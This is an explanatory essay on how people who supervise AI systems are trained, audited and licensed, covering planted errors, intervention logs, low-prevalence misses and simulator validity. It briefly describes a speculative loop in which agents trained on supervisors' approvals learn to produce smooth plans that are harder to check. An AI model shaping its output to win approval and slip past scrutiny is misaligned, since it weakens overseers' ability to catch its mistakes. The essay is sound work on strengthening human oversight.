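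Adaptation may not explain the adaptive group's better result. That group received feedback after every scenario, while the others received it only at the end of a quiz. The fixed group also practised only at novice level, but four of the ten questions in the final test were at intermediate level and counted double, making up 57% of the marks. An instructor who gave immediate feedback and moved everyone up to intermediate exercises might have achieved the same result. A fair test would give both groups the same feedback and the same range of difficulty, and vary only who decides when to move on.

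A single measure of difficulty is too crude for training people to supervise AI. A navigator may be good at rejecting illegal turns in heavy traffic and still overlook a ship the system failed to detect. The training program should track her misses and unnecessary interventions for each kind of failure and give her more practice where she is weak. It should also show her how common each failure is in real work, because an exercise full of undetected ships will otherwise lead her to overestimate the risk.

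### How the skill fades

Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills they no longer use. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend her argument to people who supervise software agents, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that a supervisor who approves an agent's work all day gets less practice at the task, thinks less critically and loses track of what the agent is doing, and so becomes worse at catching its mistakes.

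This position paper reports no new experiment, but the research it cites gives some support to parts of its argument. Experienced developers supervising coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. In early studies, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less brain connectivity, and programmers describe approving an agent's actions as stultifying. But shortcuts and boredom are not the same as a lasting loss of ability, and writing an essay with AI is different from supervising an AI system.

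Researchers can look for skill loss more directly in medicine, by examining how doctors perform without AI after they have got used to having it. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes students and trainees as especially vulnerable to deskilling, citing a 2025 study of colonoscopists by Budzyń and colleagues. A study of practising doctors is only indirect evidence about students, who may never acquire the skill. Comparing doctors before and after they start using AI also can't establish by itself what caused a decline, since their patients or workload may have changed too. A comparison group that never used the AI would help to separate these explanations.

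Mitchell and colleagues also describe a more speculative feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train agents. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth, simplified plans, which are harder to examine critically, and supervision will get worse. Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and developers could interrupt it by checking approvals against independent evidence that the work was sound.

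Supervision might also build skill. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that people learn to judge an AI's output by checking it as they use it. This too is a model rather than a finding, and it doesn't cover practice without correct feedback. The two accounts are compatible if the effect on skill depends on what the supervisor does all day. Supervisors practise their judgement when they work out whether each plan is sound, but not when they just click "approve". Researchers could test this by assigning some supervisors to verify a sample of decisions, with feedback, and others only to approve them, then testing both groups months later with and without the AI.

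Mitchell and colleagues recommend that supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI, rotate between assisted and unassisted work, and receive retraining. They also suggest planting errors in an agent's work and giving supervisors who miss them a break, a change of task or a refresher.

A single missed error is a poor reason to order refresher training, because a supervisor who reliably catches 90% of planted errors still has a 65% chance of missing at least one out of ten. If the employer orders a refresher only after three or more misses out of ten, that supervisor has a 7% chance of being sent on one unnecessarily, while someone whose catch rate has fallen to 60% has an 83% chance of being sent.

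The teaching experiments don't show how often people need refreshers, because they tested people soon after the lessons. The Wikipedia workers could even reread their own rules during the test. To find a suitable interval, an employer could test separate groups of supervisors one, three and six months after training, with no practice of those skills in between. It could then schedule the refresher before performance falls below the required standard. Each group should take the test only once, because looking for planted errors is itself practice.

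### When an update changes the failures

A supervisor who remembers everything she learned can still be wrong about the system if its developer has since changed it. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag point out that whenever the AI's behaviour changes, the person's mental model has to change too.

Failure patterns can change a great deal between models. In one set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five kinds that GPT-3.5-turbo got wrong at least a third of the time, but only one for the newer GPT-4o. So at least four of the five warnings a user might have learned for the older model were out of date.

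Suppose the traffic-light tool receives an update that makes it much better at night but worse in the rain:

| Photographs | Old tool | Updated tool | Trainee alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 taken on dry days | 95% | 95% | 85% |
| 200 taken on rainy days | 95% | 70% | 85% |
| 200 taken at night | 50% | 90% | 80% |

The tool's overall accuracy rises from 86% to 89%. But if the trainee still follows it by day and overrules it at night, her accuracy falls from 92% to 87%. She would now be more accurate if she accepted all of its answers. If she learns to overrule it only in the rain, her accuracy returns to 92%.

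She is unlikely to discover this on her own, just as few participants in the heart-sound trial mentioned the system's decline until the researchers asked.

Refresher training therefore needs two schedules. Supervisors can practice the underlying task at regular intervals, because that skill fades with time. Lessons about the system's failures should come with each significant update, before supervisors start work with the new version, even if they had a refresher the week before.

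To prepare those lessons, the employer can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and pick out those where one is right and the other wrong. Forty rainy photographs would reveal the change in the traffic-light tool, since the old version would get about two wrong and the new one about 12. Rare failures are much harder to find. If an update raised an error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the new version would still have a 67% chance of making no errors in 40 cases.

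The refresher should cover both what the system now does well and its new weaknesses. Otherwise, a navigator who learned to distrust the old version in fog will keep taking over even when the new version's plans are good. She needs to practise leaving those plans alone, in exercises that also include cases where the new version fails.

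## What intervention records from real work show

A log of interventions builds up while supervisors work, whereas tests and refreshers take them away from their jobs. The company running the Norwegian ferries must log every manual override, and the maker of a coding agent can count how often users stop it. But an employer can learn very little about a supervisor's skill from the number of interventions.

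### Why the rate of intervention does not measure skill

A supervisor's intervention rate is the share of the system's decisions that she overrules. It has two parts:

Intervention rate = (share of decisions that are wrong × hit rate) + (share that are right × false-alarm rate)

Suppose three supervisors each see 10,000 decisions, of which 5% are wrong:

| Supervisor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong decisions stopped | Wrong decisions missed | Right decisions overruled | Intervention rate | Share of interventions that were necessary |
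|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 80% | 2% | 400 | 100 | 190 | 5.9% | 68% |
| Erratic | 20% | 5% | 100 | 400 | 475 | 5.8% | 17% |
| Passive | 20% | 0.5% | 100 | 400 | 48 | 1.5% | 68% |

The skilled and erratic supervisors both intervene about 6% of the time, but the erratic one lets through four times as many wrong decisions. A manager who knows only the intervention rate is trying to work out three unknown quantities from one number.

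The intervention rate also changes when the AI system does. If an update cut the share of wrong decisions from 5% to 1%, the skilled supervisor's rate would fall from 5.9% to 2.8%, even though she was working as before. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, reports a fall in interventions among the company's own staff when they used Claude Code, its agent for writing and running programs. They intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions may have fallen because the agent made fewer mistakes, even if staff watched it just as closely.

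Two systems that are about equally accurate can need different amounts of human work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that audited patients' records, with a rule for passing some cases to a clinician. Two of the agents were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time on their own. To reach 76%, one needed a clinician to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. The difference depends on how well the rule picks out each agent's wrong answers, not on the clinician's skill.

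Product settings also affect how often users step in. Claude Code used to ask for permission before most actions, but in August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default, in which software checks each action instead. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. A log covering the change would record users stepping in far less often, even if they were as careful as before.

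An unnecessary intervention may be a deliberate test of the AI system rather than a mistake. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a plant operator whose AI system warns that a pump needs replacing. She keeps a spare ready and ignores the warning, to see whether the pump fails. Even if the warning was right, she has learned something about the system with little harm done. The log should let her record that she was experimenting.

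### Finding the misses

A reviewer can judge whether each logged intervention was necessary, sometimes with the help of a simulated replay, and calculate the share that were. This would identify the erratic supervisor but not the passive one, whose interventions are necessary as often as the skilled supervisor's. Her manager could attribute her lower intervention rate to a better AI system. Her 400 misses are among the decisions she accepted, which nobody normally checks unless something goes visibly wrong.

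#### Random audits

The most direct remedy is to check some of the accepted decisions:

1. Draw a random sample of the decisions that the supervisor accepted.
2. Mix in some that she overruled, so that the auditor cannot guess what she did.
3. Have a qualified person judge each one by a written standard, without seeing the supervisor's verdict.
4. Multiply the share of accepted decisions that were wrong by the number she accepted, to estimate her misses.

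The skilled supervisor accepted 9,410 decisions. An audit of 400 of them would find about four wrong, which suggests 94 misses overall. Since the supervisor caught 400 errors, the estimated hit rate is 400/494, or 81%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 94%. An audit of the passive supervisor would find about 16 wrong decisions, which gives a hit rate of 20% and an interval of about 14% to 31%. An audit of this size is too small to rank two good supervisors, but it can easily distinguish a good one from a poor one.

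Rare errors need much larger audits, because a sample of 400 will probably contain none if only one accepted decision in 1,000 is wrong.

Measuring how often users let harm through requires a random sample of sessions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic used an AI model to grade sessions that its safety software had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures do not show that rate for all sessions, because the unflagged ones are missing. The comparison between the modes is also uncertain, since people who choose to approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work.

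#### Second reviews

If a second supervisor judges the same decisions independently, the overlap between the two sets of findings can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the first supervisor finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, including 24 of the first one's 40. The second has found 60% of the errors the first found. If she also found 60% of those the first missed, her 30 are 60% of the total, so there were about 50 errors. Together they found 46, so both missed about four.

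Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and seeing how many of those turn up in the next catch. The method fails if some errors are much harder to spot than others. If two reviewers both catch the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, their findings will overlap a great deal and the estimate will be too low. A second reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved a decision may also check it less carefully.

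#### Planted errors

Audits and second reviews can only find errors that the system happened to make. An employer can instead plant as many errors as it needs in live work and know the correct answer for each. Airports have used this method for years.

### Fictional weapons in airport baggage

Threat image projection inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other banned items into the images of passengers' bags. The principle is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to Broadbent's 1964 discussion of people who monitored radar or inspected industrial goods.

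Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million fictional items projected into images of bags, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The machines were set to add an item to 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspected something pressed a button, and the machine immediately showed whether the item was fictional. If it was, she examined the bag again without it. Otherwise, staff inspected the bag further.

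A screener's score is her hit rate, the share of projected items she reports. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise staff for their scores.

#### How many items a fair score needs

The machine places a random item at a random position in whatever bag comes along, so some screeners get easier images than others. Over a few images, luck can affect a screener's score more than skill does. Buser and colleagues measured the scores' reliability, the share of variation that comes from real differences between people, by splitting each screener's record in half at random and checking how well the two halves agreed.

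Reliability rises with the length of the record. If a record has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that one k times as long will have:

Reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Doubling a record with a reliability of 0.7, for example, raises it to 0.82. The formula fitted the airport's data closely and gave these numbers of projected items per screener:

| Reliability | Items needed, first half-year | Items needed, last half-year |
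|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

Buser and colleagues consider a reliability of 0.7 enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners saw too few items to reach 0.8, and none saw enough to reach 0.9.

For most AI supervisors, such numbers would take a long time to collect. Someone who reviews 50 decisions a day, with errors planted in 3% of them, sees three planted errors every two days. If those errors were as informative as the airport's images, she would need about five months of work to reach 159.

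The number needed doubled because the images became too easy. As the average hit rate reached about 90%, most screeners had nearly the same score, and the small differences between them were mostly luck. The screeners may have become better at the job or just learned the images, and the data don't show which. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%. Earlier, Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005) recommended using a large, representative image library and taking each image's difficulty into account.

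#### Whether the score predicts real detection

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real banned items through security. Screeners caught 79% of the items in 1,184 tests. Screeners with higher projection scores had higher odds of passing a covert test, by almost half for each standard deviation in score. An increase of that size would raise an average screener's chance of passing from 79% to about 85%.

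The score therefore measures something real, but the difference is modest, and one screener's score is a poor predictor of whether she will catch the next bomb. Screeners also caught a larger share of projected items than of real ones, so a score of 90% does not mean a screener will find 90% of real weapons.

One reason may be that projected items look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger found in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that screeners judged about a third of one airport's images unrealistic. If a screener recognises a badly inserted gun by its edges, her success doesn't show that she would recognise a real one.

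A more basic weakness is that the score ignores false alarms, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would score 100%. The airport's system counted only the total number of ordinary bags that screeners rejected, and many of those were rejected for large bottles of liquid or laptops left inside, so the researchers could not calculate d′ or the criterion. Some systems avoid this problem by showing complete pre-recorded bags, with and without weapons.

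The feedback can also mislead screeners. When told that an image contains no projected item, they may assume the bag is safe, although it could contain a real weapon. Covert tests guard against this by reminding them that some threats are real.

Researchers can still use projection data to answer questions that a simulator test cannot easily address. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, mentions a study of working screeners whose detection performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. An employer could use such a result to set the length of a shift at the screen without scoring any individual.

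#### Planting errors in an AI system's work

Missing a fictional gun gives a screener no reason to distrust the X-ray machine, because the machine didn't make a mistake. An error planted in an AI system's output looks like the system's own, so it can reduce the supervisor's trust in the system, which is Bainbridge's objection to deliberate failures. The employer can limit this loss of trust by revealing each planted error straight after the supervisor's decision and reporting the system's real error rate separately.

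The planted error must also be harmless if the supervisor misses it. If the error is a false diagnosis, a second person must be ready to withdraw it before the patient is treated. If it is a planned turn towards another ship, it should be planted only in a simulator.

### What records of software agents show

Software makes it easier to plant a test hazard safely, because a program can display a dangerous command without running it. Anthropic did this in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, which it reported when it made auto mode the default. The testers used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through the session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command.

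Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the planted command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the warning by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi that approving an agent's work all day makes people worse at supervising it. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Unless Anthropic chose at random when the command appeared, the testers who saw it late may have been those who clicked through requests fastest.

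The experiment is strong evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command, but the 13.6% figure may not apply to ordinary users, who have their own files to lose. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because its automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic suggests that many users approve requests by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish this, because if fewer than 3% of requests are bad, a perfect supervisor would approve more than 97% of them. Plans may deserve rejection more often, or users may reject sound plans because they prefer a different approach. The planted command is much better evidence because Anthropic knew it should be blocked.

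#### Reviewers of AI-written code

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. The records covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews:

- approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%
- requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%
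- comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review

The proposed changes did not get smaller. Approvals of human programmers' work in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not just becoming more lenient towards everyone.

The paper considers three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was usually good, had too much to review, or approved out of habit. The paper favours habit combined with a growing workload, because reviewers commented less as they approved more. But reviewers mostly comment when they find something wrong, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time in the queue, so it does not show how long reviewers spent reading.

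*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, weakens the case for habit. It confirmed the rise in approvals but found no decline in how varied, informative, technically specific or actionable the comments were. Their average length also hardly changed. Each reviewer's comments changed in content or style over time, but not all in the same direction. So when reviewers commented, they seem to have done it as well as before. Neither paper measured the code's quality, so neither can show whether reviewers overlooked more faults.

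*Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating reviewers and inspecting the work of anyone with a long run of approvals. Such a run may justify an audit but not a reprimand, because it is weak evidence of carelessness. If 1% of a system's decisions are wrong, the skilled supervisor from the earlier example has a 24% chance of approving any given 50 decisions in a row.

### Complacency or a better strategy

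Anthropic's study of autonomy found that experienced users let Claude Code run without any manual approval more often, but also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops.

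Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. A beginner approves each action in advance and has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. This is plausible and fits the difference between approving proposals and watching a running system.

Experienced users may interrupt more often without being better at catching mistakes. They may give the agent harder tasks, on which it makes more mistakes, so they could interrupt more often even if they caught a smaller share of those mistakes. They may also interrupt to change their instructions rather than to correct an error.

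The experienced users may also differ from the new users in ways other than experience. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable had probably stopped using it long before they reached that number. Anthropic points out that part of the rise in automatic approval may also come from users discovering a setting that suits them.

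Three explanations therefore remain, and they make different predictions about errors on tasks of the same difficulty:

| Explanation | Share of the agent's decisions that are wrong | Share of wrong decisions that users catch | Serious errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent improved | Falls | Stays the same | Fall |
| Users became complacent | Stays the same | Falls | Rise |
| Users found a better strategy | Stays the same | Stays the same or rises for serious errors | Stay the same or fall |

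A company could separate them by following the same users over time, auditing random sessions from their first weeks and later months, and counting the serious errors they left uncorrected. A stronger test would randomly assign users either to approve every action or to watch and interrupt, and plant the same harmless fake errors in both groups' work. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers shows that approving each action can work badly, but it covered only requests for permission, so it doesn't show that watching and interrupting works better.

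### What repetition and unclear impact do to supervisors

Logs also leave out how supervisors feel about the work, which may affect how long they keep doing it well. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months as they supervised an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. Each week the tutors read anonymised past conversations and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour in at least five of them. They skipped most of the term's 2,493 interactions.

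The tutors found the work repetitive, tiring and boring. They had enough freedom and could manage the workload, but doubted that the work was worth the effort. Seven of the eight said in the first workshop that they did not know whether their feedback had any effect. For the first two months it had none, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before changing the assistant. The researchers used the feedback to revise the assistant's instructions once, in week nine. Even after that, all eight were unsure about their impact.

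The tutors also had no agreed standard for good answers. One tutor noticed having treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Practice would not fix this kind of inconsistency, which might look like a lack of skill in the records. Someone first has to decide how much help the assistant should give a student.

The researchers added six features to the interface. Tutors particularly liked a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. These made the work more varied and less lonely, but they could not give tutors a standard to work to or show them what effect their feedback had.

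The study also shows how logs can mislead. One tutor commented on the assistant's mistakes through a feature meant for messaging students, because it allowed more precise feedback than the proper form. Before the sharing page existed, tutors exchanged conversations through unlogged private channels. Once tutors could filter conversations, the ones they reviewed were no longer a representative sample, so the faults they reported could not be used to estimate how often the assistant went wrong.

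The study included only eight tutors and covered about three weeks on the new interface, so it cannot establish how common these problems are. It also did not measure whether bored tutors missed more errors. But an employer can cheaply act on the tutors' main complaint by telling supervisors the result of each intervention.

### How being measured changes behaviour

Supervisors who know that someone counts their interventions may change how often they intervene. Suppose a manager worries about rubber-stamping and expects each supervisor to overrule 5% of decisions. If only 1% are wrong, a supervisor who catches every error among 1,000 decisions will overrule 10, and must also overrule 40 correct decisions to meet the target. A target for few interventions, like the one for the Norwegian ferries, puts pressure on supervisors to intervene less.

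Scoring people on planted errors alone has a similar flaw. Screeners who can lose pay for missing images but not for needless searches have a reason to press the button whenever they are in doubt. An employer who rewards supervisors for their scores should base those scores on the weighted total of both kinds of error.

Monitoring also depends on the staff's cooperation. Supervisors need to record honest reasons for intervening, and the most useful information about a near miss often comes from the person who almost let the error through. Supervisors who expect punishment will write whatever reason is safest for them. They may also focus on recognising planted errors, or warn each other when one appears.

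The employer should therefore tell supervisors in advance that it plants errors, who sees the results and what happens after a low score. At first it can use the results only for training and for fixing displays or workloads, because an individual's score is unreliable for months. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied discussed each covert test with the screeners involved, then reviewed the recorded X-ray image to judge how difficult the test had been. The employer should likewise discuss missed errors with supervisors and make allowances when hardly anyone could have seen the error.

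## Whether a simulator score shows competence

A navigator who stops 48 of 50 bad plans in a simulator has shown what she could do that day, with those plans. A licence to supervise ships alone makes a larger claim, about years of watches with a system that will change. Specialists in testing call the reasoning that leads from a score to such a claim a validity argument. For a supervisor of an AI system, it needs six premises:

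1. The test scenarios represent the work.
2. The reference answers are right.
3. The score is stable, so she would do about as well on another day.
4. She behaves at work as she did in the simulator.
5. Her skill lasts until the next test.
6. The AI system stays the same.

If each premise had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, there would be only a 53% chance that all six held.

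### Scenarios, answers and luck

An examiner cannot take a random sample of a new system's failures, because most of them have not happened yet. The test scenarios come from incidents, near misses and imagination, and the system may fail in ways that none of these suggested. The best response is to limit the licence to the conditions tested. A supervisor who has passed a test on daylight crossings in a fjord can receive a licence only for daylight crossings in fjords. Designers of autonomous ships already limit the ships in this way by stating an operational design domain. *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, an article from IMarEST, a professional institute for marine engineers, quotes the definition of this term as the "design range in which a system can operate as intended".

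The share of failures a supervisor catches depends on the mix of failures she faces. Suppose she catches 95% of bad turns but only 40% of the system's failures to detect a ship. In a test with equal numbers of each, she catches 67.5% of failures. If undetected ships account for one in ten real failures and bad turns for the rest, she will catch 89.5% at work. If undetected ships account for nine in ten, she will catch 45.5%. If the examiner reports a separate score for each kind of failure, the employer can recalculate the total once the real mix becomes clearer.

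The reference answers can be wrong even when the experts agree, so the test should include some planted errors whose consequences are certain.

Luck can make scores unstable, especially when a test has too few scenarios or allows retakes. Someone with a 20% chance of passing by luck has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Using fresh scenarios for each attempt stops candidates from memorising the answers but doesn't reduce the effect of luck. The examiner can reduce it by adding up the results of all the attempts instead of counting only the best one.

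### Errors that are common in tests and rare at work

The weakest of the six premises is that people behave at work as they do in the simulator. A practical test has to include many bad decisions by the AI system, but a system good enough to use makes few. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured the effect in a working hospital. They took 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, gave them fictitious names and added them to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three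 hours, knowing they were in a study.

| | In the clinic, about 1% with cancer | In the laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The first two rows are the published results, and the other two are calculated from them using signal detection formulas. The radiologists missed two and a half times as many cancers in the clinic as in the laboratory. All 15 cancers missed in the clinic were visible, since at least one of the six laboratory readers found each of them, and all six found the same seven.

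Most of the change seems to come from the threshold, which moved by 0.44. That shift alone would have raised the miss rate from 12% to about 23%. The rest of the increase reflects a lower d′, but with only 50 cancers, that drop could easily be due to chance.

A larger body of evidence is consistent with this. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches where the target was present 1% to 30% of the time and searches where it was present about half the time. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but d′ did not change significantly. Professionals showed much the same shift as novices. The true average shift may be smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies. Few of the experiments used target rates below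 1%, where many AI systems would operate.

A supervisor's chance of catching an error may depend on how rare that kind of error is. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A ship's planner that makes a bad decision once in 100 encounters might fail to detect a kayak once in 10,000, and the supervisor's chance of catching that failure could be far below her average for all its errors.

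None of these people were overruling an AI system's decisions, though the radiologists had overlays from computer-aided detection software on their images. Looking for a tumour in a still image differs from judging a planned turn, and a navigator who receives an alert knows that something needs her attention. However, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments in which drivers were also more likely to miss road hazards when hazards became rare, and driving is closer to watching a running system.

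The hospital study has another weakness as a test of rarity, because the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues point out that motivation should have improved performance in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. This ambiguity matters less to an examiner than to a psychologist, because an examination differs from work in all these ways at once and she needs to know how much the combined difference inflates a score.

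#### Correcting for the difference

An examiner could set a stricter pass mark to allow for the shift. If a supervisor's threshold moves as far as the radiologists' did and her d′ stays the same, she must miss no more than about 5% of bad plans in the test to miss no more than 12% at work. The size of the correction is a guess until somebody measures how far the threshold shifts in her own job.

If bad plans were as rare in the test as they are at work, the test would need too many runs, so it is better to measure two things separately. The simulator, with its many errors, measures whether the supervisor can tell a bad plan from a sound one. A few errors planted in live work, where this is safe, show how readily she intervenes there. Evans and colleagues suggest using their method as a routine audit of radiologists.

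Planted errors may be more useful for measuring how often people miss rare errors than for reducing those misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempted remedies, including slower responses and working in pairs. Only one, giving people short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, increased the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. An employer could try a similar burst in the simulator before a shift.

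Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In a simulator with many planted errors, such feedback teaches trainees that the system is fallible. At work, where nearly every decision is sound, the same feedback would mostly confirm that there was nothing to find. It therefore makes sense to tell supervisors about the errors they missed, but to confirm less often that a plan they accepted was fine.

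### Knowing that it is a test

Candidates also know that an examiner is watching. They will check the radar in a test even if they would skip it at four in the morning on the job, and some will intervene just to show that they are alert. A test therefore measures what people can do when they try, rather than their usual performance, which employers mostly depend on.

This makes failing a simulator test more informative than passing it. A navigator who misses a collision course while an examiner watches is unlikely to do better alone on a quiet night, unless she misunderstood the equipment or was overwhelmed by nerves. A navigator who passes has shown that she has the skill, but she may not use it on the job. Simulator tests are therefore better suited to screening out unprepared people than to guaranteeing that those who pass will perform well.

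### What a simulator has to reproduce

A simulator can look realistic, with moving waves and working instruments, or it can reproduce the cues, uncertainty and time pressure of the job. Research on pilots suggests that these demands matter more than appearance when the skill is recognising trouble.

In *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), Casner, Geven and Williams put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots through emergencies in a high-fidelity simulator. When the emergencies unfolded as they had in training, all 18 responded correctly. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. The simulator was equally realistic in both cases, but only the unfamiliar versions required the pilots to work out what was happening.

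Dutch researchers later tested whether varied practice would help. Twenty airline pilots each flew 14 short practice runs with engine or rudder failures, in a simulated light aircraft few of them knew. Half repeated the same runs and were told beforehand what would fail. The other half heard only that something would go wrong on the first run of each pair, and the failures, their timing and the wind kept changing. All 20 then flew a circuit in which an engine lost power and the rudder later became largely ineffective. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice.

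A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 20 people. The varied group did no better with an unrelated fault in the airspeed display, so they had probably learned how to handle uneven thrust rather than how to stay calm. After practice, the researchers gave both groups a landing exercise with an announced rudder failure, and the groups' use of the controls did not differ significantly. An examiner who relied on that exercise would have rated the groups about equal.

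Realistic demands on a ship's supervisor would include other work to do at the same time, long periods when nothing happens, and failures she has not rehearsed. The Storfjorden test had no quiet periods because every run began with an alert.

The pilots' surprise flight took place in a simulator soon after practice, so it shows that their training transferred to a new problem, but not that it would transfer to a real aircraft or last until the following year. Flight schools measure transfer to aircraft by the flying hours saved. If ten hours in a simulator reduce the aircraft time students need to reach a standard from 40 hours to 35, each simulator hour saves half an hour of flying, a transfer ratio of 0.5. This is evidence that simulator practice teaches something useful, but not that the student with the highest simulator score will be the best pilot.

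To check whether a simulator score predicts performance at work, an employer has to compare the two. Covert tests at the European airport made this comparison possible for its screeners. An employer of AI supervisors could compare simulator scores with the results of audits and harmless planted errors. If only people with high scores get the job, their scores will vary little and the test will look less predictive than it is. To get a wider range of scores, the employer could also let some people who narrowly failed work during the first year alongside a qualified supervisor who checks every decision.

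### Licences that expire

A simulator score goes out of date as the supervisor's skill fades and as developers update the system. No test can prevent either change, but a licence based on the score can be made to expire, and older professions offer two models for doing this.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactor operators for a particular plant. It has long required them to pass an operating test every year, partly in a simulator, and a written examination every two years, usually with a pass mark of 80%. In the simulator, examiners watch for critical tasks, which are actions that have a clear cue and affect safety if the crew omits them. A licence lasts six years, but an operator must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep it active, so the regulator relies on recent practice as well as on a score.

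Airline pilots also return to the simulator for regular checks, typically once or twice a year, and they need a separate qualification for each type of aircraft. These checks must be standardised to be fair, which makes them predictable. Casner and his colleagues exposed this weakness, and in the 2010s aviation authorities moved to make training for surprise mandatory. Neither profession's examination shows how someone behaves on an uneventful night, so employers and regulators still depend on incident reports, supervised work and colleagues who can notice a lapse.

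Both models rely on the machine changing slowly. A reactor's control room stays in use for decades, whereas an AI developer can change overnight how a system fails. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) concludes that training will need constant reassessment as the AI's capabilities change, and that teams should practise with both accurate and inaccurate AI. A supervisor's licence should therefore name the version of the system it covers. Retesting everyone after every update would be impractical if updates came monthly, but the employer can retest only after updates that change how the system fails.

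### Supervisors of autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the MASS Code, a safety code for autonomous ships. According to IMarEST, the code has applied on a non-mandatory basis since July 2026, and the IMO aims for a mandatory version in 2032.

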